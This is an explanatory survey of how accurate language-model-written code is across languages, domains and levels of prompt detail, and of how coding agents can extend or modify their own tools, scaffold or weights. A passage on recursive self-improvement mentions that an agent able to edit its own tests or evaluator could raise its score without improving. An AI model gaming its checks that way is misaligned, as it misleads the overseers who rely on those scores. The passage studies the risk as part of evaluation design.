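# Reliability of Code Written by Language Models, and Whether Models Can Use It to Extend or Modify Themselves

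## How a language model writes, runs and keeps code

A language model is a program that continues text. Its training data contain a lot of source code, so it can continue a description of a task with a program that performs the task. What it writes depends on its weights, the numbers inside the model that are adjusted during training. An agent is a language model together with a program that runs it in a loop. The program carries out the commands that the model writes, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This program, with its prompts, tools, memory and control logic, is the scaffold, which many writers call the harness.

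Most of the code an agent writes goes into someone's project, such as a website or a data analysis, but some of it extends or modifies the agent itself. A model can write a tool and keep it for later jobs, edit the scaffold it runs in, or write training code that changes its weights. A mistake in such code remains in the system that writes the next program, so the accuracy of model-written code directly affects what self-modifying agents can do.

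### From a request to a working program

Suppose a user asks an agent to total the amounts in a file called `sales.csv`. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a real scaffold handles a request, using OpenAI's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, as the example. The same outline fits other coding agents.

The scaffold first builds a prompt that ends with the user's sentence. Before that sentence, Codex puts general instructions, a list of tools with their parameters (the main one runs shell commands), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the current directory. The model receives the prompt as tokens, integers that stand for fragments of text, and generates new tokens in reply. The reply ends in either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to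 run a particular command. The scaffold finds the tool call in the reply and executes it, since the model has no direct access to the computer.

In this invented case the first tool call saves and runs a short program:

```python
import csv
total = 0
for row in csv.DictReader(open("sales.csv")):
    total += float(row["amount"])
print(total)
```

One amount in the file is written "1,250.00", so Python stops with the error `could not convert string to float: '1,250.00'`. The scaffold appends the tool call and the error to the prompt and calls the model again. The new reply contains a corrected line, `total += float(row["amount"].replace(",", ""))`. The scaffold runs the new version, appends the printed total and makes a third call. The third reply is a sentence with the answer and contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

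The correction depended on the error message. If the file had listed refunds as positive amounts, the program would have printed a wrong total and the scaffold would have had no error to pass on. The same happens when tests are too weak to catch a mistake.

Willison writes in *How coding agents work* that a simple loop of this kind takes a few dozen lines of code, but that a good one takes much more work. Some of that work goes into containing the programs the model writes. These are often wrong, so scaffolds commonly run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A sandbox may not cover every tool. Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool, for example, but tools that the user adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

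The model is also stateless, as Willison explains, so each call starts with no memory of earlier ones. The second call could take account of the comma only because the scaffold resent the whole conversation, including the error. When a conversation grows too long for the context window (the maximum number of tokens in one call), Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in. The model retains nothing about the comma after the conversation ends, so a later request can produce the same bug. Later runs can use what was learned only if it is saved where they will load it.

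### Pass@1 and pass@k

Model output varies from one attempt to the next, so researchers measure accuracy over many attempts. Pass@1 is the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all the tests. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k programs does. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard way to estimate pass@k, along with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with about eight tests each. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because the model's training data already included much of GitHub, the main public store of source code. They ran the generated programs instead of comparing their text with a reference solution, because very different programs can compute the same thing and wrong programs often scored higher on textual similarity than right ones.

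Generating k programs per problem and checking whether any passes would work, but the result would jump about from run to run. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n (they used 200), counted the c programs that passed, and computed for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then averaged over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k programs contains no success.

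In an example with five programs, A and B pass and C, D and E fail. Three of the ten possible pairs (CD, CE and DE) contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Averaging over all the pairs gives the right value in the long run because every pair of different programs is a fair two-attempt trial. Pass@1 is the plain success rate, 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Calculating pass@2 directly from pass@1, as 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, gives a result that is too low on average because it allows for drawing the same failed program twice.

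In 2021 the 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Those scores are now out of date, but the gap between them still matters because the measure used, pass@k, assumes that there is a way to pick out the program that works. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with a hundred attempts when tests were used to choose among them. Without tests, choosing the program that the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of a hundred attempts came from using the tests to choose.

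Success rates also vary widely between problems, which an average hides. Chen and colleagues give single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three sample problems. At the lowest rate, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one correct solution.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts succeed. This stricter measure is more informative for code that many later runs will rely on. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a pass^3 of only about 42%, while its pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is above 98%. Both measures matter for self-modification, because an agent searching for a better version of one of its tools can fail many times as long as a test finds the one that works, but the version it adopts has to work on every call.

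Anthropic also notes that a score for an agent measures the model and the scaffold working together. A change to either can move it.

### Four things the code can change

| What the code changes | How long the change lasts | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The current answer | The user keeps the result; the agent is as before | Ordinary task solving |
| A stored tool, skill or helper program | As long as later runs can find it and call it | Self-extension |
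| The scaffold | Every later run, until someone reverts it | Self-modification |
| The weights | Every later run that uses those weights, under any scaffold | Self-modification |

The last two rows count as self-modification only if the agent makes the change. An engineer who improves a scaffold is doing ordinary software maintenance.

Whether a stored tool counts as part of the scaffold is partly a matter of convention. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as weights plus scaffold and counts tools as part of the scaffold. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts tools, skills and memory in a separate category from the code that controls execution. The separation is useful in practice because deleting an added tool restores the old agent, whereas an edit to the control code affects every run.

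An agent commonly edits a file by supplying the old text and the new text, and the scaffold finds the old text and replaces it. Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Edit* that a single whitespace mismatch makes such an edit fail. Rewriting the whole file avoids the matching problem but uses many more tokens.

The format in which a model must write its edits can greatly affect how often it fixes code correctly. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) tested sixteen models on 180 repair tasks under three edit formats. The tasks were to fix small bugs planted in files from React, a widely used JavaScript library. One format required a patch in a strict syntax, which many models got wrong. Another labelled each line with a short code, so the model could refer to a line without retyping it. Grok Code Fast 1's success rate rose from 6.7% to 68.3% when only the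 edit tool changed. The bugs were mechanical, such as a flipped operator or a deleted check, so most of the difficulty was in making the edit. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

One way for an agent to deal with a clumsy edit tool is to work around it. When it gets a "string not found" error, it rereads the file, copies the line with the right indentation and tries again. This changes the current answer and fixes the user's bug, but the agent will have the same tool on its next run.

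A model can also write a replacement for an existing tool. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, built an agent that starts with only shell commands. The standard command for replacing text, `sed`, returns a success code even when the text to replace is missing, so an agent can carry on as if the file had changed. Their agent wrote its own editing script that prints a warning in that case, without changing the loop that ran the agent. A script like this is self-extension if later runs can access it, but only a step in completing one task if it is deleted with the task's sandbox.

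A change to the scaffold goes into the agent's own source code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent access to its own code in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, whose name refers to a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. The agent's original edit tool could only display and overwrite whole files. One of the agent's modifications was a tool that displays chosen lines and replaces strings, and versions descended from the modified agent inherited it. The new tool uses the same find-and-replace design whose failures Bölük measured, so it is an improvement only over the original tool.

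In the SWE-Edit experiments, Zhang and colleagues handed file viewing and file editing to separate calls to a smaller model, which took plain-language instructions. Across three main models, the share of edits that went through without a formatting error rose from 76–82% to 94–96%. The share of tasks solved rose by only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points on 100 real software issues, each run twice, and chance could account for some of that gain. On the full set of 500 issues, with GPT-5 as the main model, the gain was 2.1 points. Formatting errors are one of several reasons why an agent fails, so greatly reducing them can have little effect on how many tasks it solves.

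Finally, training can build the skill into the model's weights. The same team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 3,500 edits drawn from GitHub to choose between find-and-replace and a whole-file rewrite for each edit. Training rewarded output that matched the true edit, ignoring whitespace and comments, and edit success rose by 12.5 points. Researchers designed and ran this training. It would have been self-modification if an agent had written the training program and launched it on its own model. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower, costlier and more global in their effects. A scaffold edit also leaves text that a person can read.

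### When the change reaches the improver

An agent that rewrites its edit tool will use the new tool the next time it edits itself. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, which is self-modification that makes a system better at making further improvements. The part of a system that proposes changes is called the improver. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the improver is the same coding agent that takes the tests, and it edits its own code. A key assumption, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that higher scores on coding benchmarks indicate a better ability to self-modify.

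That assumption holds only in some cases. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates a task agent, which solves problems, from a meta agent, which edits agents. Gains in one job carry over to the other when both need the same skills, so an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

Even in programming, several rounds of successful self-modification do not amount to recursive self-improvement, because the improver may be no better at the end than at the start and may only have had more turns. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) propose giving the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then testing the successors each one produces. They also single out changes to the evaluator, the part that determines what counts as success, because an agent that can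 edit its own tests can raise its score without improving.

### An agent is software

Xia and colleagues observe that software agents are themselves software, so an agent can modify them like any other code. How well self-modification works depends on how often the model writes a good change and how well a check separates good changes from bad ones. Suppose a model proposes 100 edits to a scaffold, of which 30 help and 70 do harm. A check that accepts every good edit and one in ten bad ones keeps 37 edits, 7 of them harmful. If the check instead accepts half of the bad edits, it keeps 65, and 35 of those are harmful, so more than half of the edits the agent keeps make it worse. If a stronger model raises the number of good edits to 60, the same lax check keeps 80, of which 20 are harmful.

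Checks range from those that take almost no computation to those that take a great deal. The editor in *SWE-agent* (2024) automatically checks the syntax after each edit. If an edit introduces an error, the editor reverts it and returns the error, the original text and the failed version. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version of itself on ten tasks before running longer tests, to confirm that it can still edit code. A version that has lost that ability cannot repair itself, and the system discards it.

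Passing such a check is weaker evidence for a scaffold edit than for an ordinary program. Zhou and colleagues write that tests evaluate a concrete piece of software, while an update to an agent may influence many future decisions. Some scaffold faults also produce no error. Bolin reports that when OpenAI's engineers first let users connect outside tools to Codex, the scaffold failed to list those tools in a consistent order. Model providers reuse earlier computation only when the start of the prompt is identical, so when the order changed, the model had to repeat that computation. A test that checked only whether the agent solved its tasks could easily have missed this fault.

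## How accuracy varies by programming subject

The same model can solve most problems in one programming language and almost none in another. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) translated 227 hard problems and their tests into nine languages. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, had a pass@1 of 89% in Python, 52% in Racket and about 1% in MoonBit, a language whose compiler came out in December 2024.

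The changes an agent might make to itself also span different programming subjects. Its tools and scaffold are usually written in a popular language, but the scaffold may follow conventions that the model never saw in training. Training code runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and speeding it up can require specialised programming. A high score on everyday Python tasks is therefore only partial evidence of how well an agent could modify itself.

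### General rankings and subject rankings

*Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DomainCodeBench, a benchmark that tests whether the best model for general programming is also the best for particular kinds of software. It covers twelve domains that people often discussed online: blockchain, cloud services, data analysis, deep learning, desktop applications, distributed systems, enterprise applications, games, internet-connected devices, mobile applications, robotics and web development. Each domain has 200 functions from popular GitHub projects, for a total of 2,400 tasks in 15 languages. Annotators wrote a new description of each function, and ten models tried to write the function from its description and first line.

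GPT-4 scored 83.5% on HumanEval, far ahead of the next model's 52.4%, but on DomainCodeBench it came first only in games and mobile applications. DeepSeekCoder-33B, third on HumanEval with 50.6%, led the other ten domains. Two smaller models, DeepSeekCoder-6.7B and StarCoder2-15B, tied on HumanEval, but on DomainCodeBench DeepSeekCoder-6.7B scored about seven points higher in blockchain and mobile applications and about two points lower in games and deep learning. All ten models are now obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest.

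The reversal is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues scored the programs with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles the original in text and structure. They did not run the programs because running 2,400 tasks in so many frameworks would have been too complex and expensive. The HumanEval scores come from running programs, so the two sets of scores differ in what they measure as well as in subject. GPT-4 may simply have written in a style further from that of the originals, and some of the open models may have seen the originals in training.

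Newer and better measurements support the same conclusion. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on an index of general capability, but trails it 164 to 167 on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split on 206 professional tasks in eleven domains. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall with 19.3%, but the paper describes it as bad at software engineering.

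These differences between leading models are fairly small, but the gap can be much larger in unfamiliar programming languages. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six agents on *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a set of 80 short problems to solve in esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes. One such language, Brainfuck, has only eight single-character commands. GPT-5.4 (at its "xhigh" reasoning setting) and Kimi K2.5 scored 78.2% and 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks in Python. Across four esoteric languages, they scored 99.7% and 11.3%.

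### Current scores in five subjects

SWE-bench Verified is a useful baseline because the best models solve nearly all of it. Claude Mythos leads Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 93.9%. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the benchmark's tasks as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects.

*HPC-Bench* (Cui, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests scientific and parallel computing by giving models working scientific programs and asking them to speed up the slowest part. Part of the benchmark covers GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on a GPU, in Nvidia's CUDA language. VerilogEval tests hardware design by asking for small circuits in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe chips. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) compares the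 leading systems on VerilogEval. DeepSWE tests work on large codebases, with tasks for 91 active open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects, which limits the chance that a model saw the answers in training. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* tracks the scores.

| Subject | Benchmark and size | Check | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
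| General bug fixing | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | The project's tests | 93.9% (Claude Mythos) |
| Rare languages | EsoLang-Bench, 80 problems in each of four languages | Six hidden tests, three submissions allowed | 99.7% (GPT-5.4 xhigh) |
| Scientific and parallel code | HPC-Bench, 92 programs | Same output as the original, and no slower | 36% in three tries, on 16 threads |
| GPU kernels | HPC-Bench, 22 CUDA programs | Same output as the original, and no slower | 54% in three tries |
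| Hardware description | VerilogEval, 156 designs | Simulation of the circuit | 95.7% (MAGE, a multi-agent system) |
| Large codebases | DeepSWE 1.1, 113 tasks | Hand-written checks of behaviour | 79.0% (Muse Wonder) |

The rows differ in too many ways to rank the subjects by difficulty. For example, the HPC-Bench models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder) are roughly a year old and had to answer without running their programs. A current agent would probably do better.

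Comparisons within HPC-Bench are more informative. When the models could use only one processor core, Sonnet 4.5 produced a correct version at least as fast as the original for 72% of the programs. When they had to split the same programs across 16 threads, its rate fell to about 36%. Some of the failed parallel versions were probably correct but slow, because starting threads takes time and the average includes very small inputs. Successful parallel versions also gained more speed, with about 25% of parallel versions and 17% of single-core versions running at least 1.5 times as fast as the original. On the CUDA programs, which were already parallel, the success rate fell from around half to about 10% when versions had to be at least 1.5 times as fast as the original instead of just matching its speed.

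Other GPU benchmarks also give low scores. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) uses tasks in Triton, a Python-like GPU language, taken from changes that developers made to real AI frameworks. It runs unit tests, then measures the accuracy and speed of the whole AI model that uses the kernel. It concludes that current models cannot write correct and fast kernels for such work. Success also depends on the kind of calculation. *KernelBenchX* (2026), with 176 Triton tasks on six GPUs, attributes many failures to operations in which distant parts of the program must be consistent with each other. It also finds that repeated correction mostly makes local repairs.

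Some generated kernels beat the standard software. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) verified 22 kernels from GPT-5.6, with a median speed-up of 1.235 times and a maximum of 3.057. One kernel multiplied matrices where only the upper triangle of the result was needed. PyTorch, the usual library for this work, computes the whole result and then sets the unneeded half to zero, while the generated kernel skipped computing that half.

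In hardware design, the high VerilogEval scores apply to small, self-contained circuits. On ChipBench, a harder benchmark, the best published score for a model working alone is 30.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that combine a model with several steps of specification and checking have scored higher.

Scores on large codebases depend heavily on what counts as success. Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2 but 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change is good enough to merge into a real project (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). In the previous version, a change had to pass held-out tests and was also marked against criteria written by the project's maintainers, which covered style, project conventions and correct behaviour, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, the company that built the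 benchmark, notes that its tasks need smaller changes than DeepSWE's but are still harder for agents.

### Amount of training data

The clearest evidence about the causes comes from experiments that keep the problems the same and change only the programming language. Giagnorio and colleagues used the number of public GitHub repositories for each language as a rough measure of its available training data. Pass@1 on their hard problems was as follows.

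| Language | GitHub repositories (July 2025) | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 89% | 78% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 86% | 59% |
| R | 981,000 | 80% | 55% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69% | 65% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 84% | 54% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 73% | 52% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 52% | 32% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Accuracy does not rise steadily with the number of repositories in a language. Haskell has less than a hundredth as many repositories as Java, but o3-mini does almost as well in Haskell. GPT-4o does better in Lua than in R, which has nearly twice as many repositories, and Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's similarity to Python helps. But performance collapses below some minimum number of repositories, as it does in Gleam and MoonBit. In March 2024, the latest known end date for any of these models' training data,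 Gleam had only 560 repositories and MoonBit had 7.

The errors also fit this explanation. In the better-known languages, syntax errors typically made up under 10% of failures, though the figure for Java was about 30%. In Gleam and MoonBit, they made up most failures, and up to 90% for o3-mini in Gleam. The models often failed to write valid code, before the difficulty of the problem mattered.

Giagnorio and colleagues then tested whether a lack of data was the cause. They continued the training of two open models on about 28 million tokens of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit, and pass@1 on the hard problems rose from near zero to about 15%. These were base models, which continue text but have had no training in following instructions. To add that skill without further training, they subtracted the original base model's weights from those of its instruction-following version and added the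 difference to the newly trained model. Pass@1 then rose above 25%. A modest amount of data therefore helps a lot, but the model still performs well below its level in Racket.

### Libraries that change after training

A model's knowledge of a library ends with its training data. In 2023, for example, version 2.0 of the data-analysis library pandas removed the `append` method from its tables, after years of tutorials that used it. A model that learned mostly from older code may still write `df.append(row)`, which will stop the program with an error. An agent can usually recover, because the error message includes the missing method's name. A changed default is harder to notice. Version 0.22 of the machine-learning library scikit-learn raised the default number of trees in a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) from 10 to 100. Programs that relied on the default kept running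 but trained a different model.

There is less direct evidence that models are less accurate because a language or library changed after their training than because they had little data on it. Zheng and colleagues found poor understanding of domain-specific libraries in 77% of the outputs whose failures they analysed, but they did not separate libraries that had changed from those the model had never learned well. Results for the MoonBit language don't separate the two causes either, because MoonBit was rare and also added a feature called virtual packages in May 2025, after the models' training.

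The obvious remedy is to put current information in the prompt, and working calls to a function seem to help models more than a description of it. Giagnorio and colleagues gave models either documentation or five examples of similar code. The examples cut syntax errors by about 15%, compared with 9% for documentation. Zheng and colleagues found that details of the library functions needed for the solution raised CodeBLEU by 2 to 4 points on average, while similar code from the project raised it by 7 to 13. Part of the larger gain may come from copying, which CodeBLEU rewards because it measures similarity.

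### Automatic checking during training

Developers train models on programming partly by trial and error. The model writes a program, tests run it, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that pass. This works best where tests are accurate and easy to run, so models can be weaker in subjects with poor tests, even if plenty of code exists.

A GPU kernel has to give the right numbers and run faster than existing software, and both are hard to measure. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examines KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing problems, and cites an earlier finding that its tests overstate correctness by 31% on problems with a single operation. It traces most of the exaggeration in reported speed to TF32, a less precise number format that makes GPU arithmetic faster. A generated kernel that uses TF32 can therefore outrun software that does not, even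 if it is no better designed. Timing noise also causes errors. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, three apparent speed-ups did not hold up when measured more cleanly. Training a model on such scores would reward some kernels for lower precision or timing noise rather than better design.

It is harder to tell whether this explains much of the difference between subjects, because AI companies rarely publish the tasks they train on. FrontierCode fits the explanation, since its extra criteria concern qualities that tests do not capture. The spread in OpenAI's success rates across types of research task also fits. Verilog fits less well. Simulation checks a circuit automatically, and *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark that goes further by using formal equivalence checking, which proves that a generated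 circuit behaves like the reference design. Models still score far lower on ChipBench than on VerilogEval, so automatic checks cannot be sufficient on their own.

### Knowledge held outside the code

Zheng and colleagues found that the most common failure, present in 97% of the outputs they analysed, was insufficient understanding of the project. In one case, GPT-4 had to fetch accounting records. It could not see the project's function for this, `self.read_group`, and used `self.accounts`, which did not exist. An agent that can search the project has a good chance of avoiding this error, so the 97% reflects the models' limited access to the project in 2024 as much as their ability.

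Search helps less when a decision depends on information that isn't in the code. In September 2026, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* tested eight agents on ten tasks from private company codebases, with eight attempts at each task. The best agent, Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded on 38.8% of attempts. One task was to correct the tax on a company's invoices. Some of the company's business clients set their own tax rate, some needed a rate from an outside tax service for each buyer's address, and some collected no tax. Exempt customers never paid tax. The instructions gave these rules, but the agent had to connect them to the company's data and to outside services. Other tasks gave agents access to tools such as Slack, email and Google Drive, where companies keep much of what their programmers know.

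Specific Labs designed the benchmark itself, and the benchmark has only ten tasks, so a single task can change the score by ten points. Still, 38.8% is far below the 93.9% on public Python bug fixes.

### Whether hard subjects only have worse tests

Low scores can come from vague prompts or faulty tests rather than a difficult subject, and this is largely the case for small Verilog circuits. In *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), GPT-5 solved 146 of VerilogEval's 156 tasks within five attempts. Seven of the ten failures were on faulty tasks. GPT-5 solved the other three when the system first expanded the prompt into a fuller specification, which brought the score to 149 of the 149 valid tasks. The system derived the added detail from the original prompt, so the three failures may have had more to do with too little analysis of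 the task than with missing facts.

Bad tests can also raise scores. KernelBench's weak tests pass kernels that are wrong, so better tests would make GPU programming look harder.

Giagnorio and colleagues used the same problems in each language and translated the tests, so vague prompts cannot explain the differences between languages. The creator of the Gleam language reviewed 50 of the translated tasks and found no major fault. On EsoLang-Bench, models solved all 80 problems in Python, but with prompting alone their best result in an esoteric language was 11.2%.

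Even a controlled comparison can measure something other than the skill it is meant to test. One GPU experiment changed only the target language, keeping the model, prompts and tests fixed, and pass@1 was 0.0% in CUDA and 10.7% in Triton. But 80% of the CUDA failures were compile errors in the surrounding C++ code, such as naming and build settings, and the model rarely got as far as the GPU calculation. The 0.0% measures the model's ability to produce a working CUDA program, but it is weak evidence about whether the model understands GPUs. Bölük's result with edit formats is similar, because a model could know the fix and still fail to deliver it.

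Vague prompts could account for some of the difference between the scores on private codebases and on DeepSWE, where the best score is 79.0%. Specific Labs admits that its private-codebase prompts are slightly underspecified, but judges them about as specific as DeepSWE's. The company made that comparison itself, and the two scores come from different models.

### Gaps that have closed and gaps that remain

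Small hardware designs used to be difficult for models but are now nearly solved. *LLM4RTL* (2026) tested several older open models with 7 billion parameters on VerilogEval, and the best three had a pass@1 of only 34% to 36%. Established but less widely used programming languages have also become easier. *CangjieBench* (2026), a benchmark for a new programming language from China, notes that Lua and R have long histories and appear in current training data, so they are no longer good examples of languages that models barely know.

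An agent can become much more accurate in esoteric programming languages without new weights. In March 2026, the highest score from prompting alone was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 xhigh achieved in Befunge-98. Agents with an interpreter did only slightly better at the time, and EsoLang-Bench listed 13.8% as the best score in Brainfuck. In experiments that Sharma and colleagues published in June, the same GPT-5.4 xhigh solved all 80 Befunge-98 problems and 79 of the 80 in Brainfuck. It could run programs without limit, keep files from one problem to the next and submit three answers per problem.

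GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it themselves. A Python program can name the memory cells and reuse tested arithmetic code, while a person or model editing raw Brainfuck has to keep track of these details unaided. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems and Opus 4.6's total fell from 64 to 27. JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python, so the agents just needed a language they already knew.

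Weaker agents could use the method only when given it as code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems with a written description of the method, but solved 64 with a small library of helper functions drawn mainly from Opus 4.6's work. With the library, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 5 to 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7, so an agent still needs some ability to combine the functions.

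This method needs an interpreter that gives quick, reliable feedback and a task that the model could already do in another language. Esoteric languages meet both requirements, and new ones such as Gleam probably do too, though Giagnorio and colleagues tested only older models that could not run the code they wrote. The method is less suited to fast parallel code, because a model can translate a familiar program without learning which version will run well on a particular chip. Models are also still far from reliable at larger hardware designs and at writing changes that maintainers would accept. There are signs of quick progress in private codebases. On Real-SWE's ten tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16.2% of attempts and the later GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%.

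## How accuracy depends on the detail of the request

A coding benchmark usually gives the model one fixed description of each problem, so its score doesn't measure how much a fuller description would help. A specification is everything the model receives about what the program must do, and a request is underspecified if it omits something that the tests or the user will check. A request to an agent that edits its own scaffold can be extremely underspecified, because the goal may be no more specific than a higher benchmark score.

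Murr, Grainger and Gao (2023) made an early comparison of prompts in *Testing LLMs on Code Generation with Varying Levels of Prompt Specificity*, using 26 small Python problems and five models, including GPT-4. In total, the models' programs passed 222 of 315 tests when the prompt contained only a description, 228 when it also contained example tests, and 231 when it contained only the example tests. These totals are too close to rank the three kinds of prompt. But when the prompt contained only tests in which `function` replaced the function's real name, the total fell to 200, so the models had been getting part of the specification from the name.

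### Forty-one prompts for each problem

In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) varied the detail more systematically. Their method, PartialOrderEval, turns each problem in an existing benchmark into 41 prompts. They applied it to HumanEval and to 120 C++ problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific code. Half of the C++ problems ask for ordinary serial code and half for code that uses OpenMP, a standard way to spread work across processor cores.

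To build the fullest prompt for each problem, Zi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a correct solution and asked for a complete step-by-step description of it. They made sure the description did not contain the full code. They then tested the prompts on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and required a pass@1 of at least 80%. They edited or regenerated the six serial prompts and 19 OpenMP prompts that fell short.

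They removed detail from the fullest prompt in three ways:

- **Summaries.** A small model condensed the prompt to at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words, which gave 7 prompts.
- **Missing paragraphs.** They kept a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the paragraphs and made four versions at each level, which gave 16 prompts.
- **Missing blocks.** They cut a continuous run of sentences covering 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the text, starting at four different places, which gave another 16.

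Adding the fullest prompt and a bare one brings the total to 41. The bare prompt has only the function's signature (its name, inputs and output type) and any setup code.

One of the OpenMP problems asks for a prefix sum, which is a list of running totals. The original description is a single sentence with an example, in which 1, 7, 4, 6, 6, 2 becomes 1, 8, 12, 18, 24, 26. A serial program can add as it goes, but a parallel program has to divide the work even though each total depends on every number before it. The 25-word summary outlines a method in which each thread works out running totals for its own chunk of the list, and the program then corrects each chunk for the ones before it. With two threads, the first turns 1, 7, 4 into 1, 8, 12, and the second turns 6, 6, 2 into 6, 12, 14. Adding 12 to each number in the second chunk gives 18, 24, 26.

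Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had the following pass@1.

| Prompt | HumanEval | OpenMP problems |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Original benchmark prompt | 86.6% | 66.7% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| 80% of the paragraphs | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Fullest prompt | 86.0% | 96.7% |

On HumanEval, accuracy rose quickly to 79.9% with a 50-word prompt and 86.0% with a 100-word prompt, which was as good as with the fullest prompt. On the OpenMP problems, accuracy kept rising up to the fullest prompt. The Llama models that Zi and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern.

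Accuracy depends less on the length of a request than on whether an essential piece is missing. On HumanEval, a 50-word summary did better than a request that kept 80% of the full paragraphs. Deleting a paragraph can remove an entire step, while a summary keeps something about each one.

### How much of the gain comes from the solution

These results are hard to interpret because added detail can give away the method. In the prefix-sum example, the original prompt describes what the program must do, while the 25-word summary explains how to do it. For an inverse Fourier transform, even the ten-word summary names the forward transform, conjugation and scaling, which are all the operations in the solution. PartialOrderEval has no prompts that describe inputs, outputs and edge cases at length while leaving out the method, so it can't separate the effect of a clearer request from the effect of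 being given part of the solution.

The revisions also inflate the score for the fullest prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 40 of the 60 OpenMP problems with the original prompts and 58 with the fullest ones, but Zi and colleagues had revised 19 of the fullest prompts because the model did badly with them. Some of those 19 first drafts may have worked occasionally, but if most failed, the model solved hardly more problems with the full set of first drafts than with the original prompts. This objection is weaker for the serial problems, because only six prompts needed revision and the score rose from 80.0% to 98.3%.

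No one seems to have repeated this experiment on 2026 models. The closest study is *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), which examines hints in SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult tasks in existing codebases. The hidden tests sometimes call a new function by a name the agent could not have known. One task is to add language detection to Ansible, a tool for managing servers. A short hint, called a declaration, gives the new function's name, file and inputs. The full hint is thirteen times as long and also gives the command to run, the languages to prefer and the error to raise.

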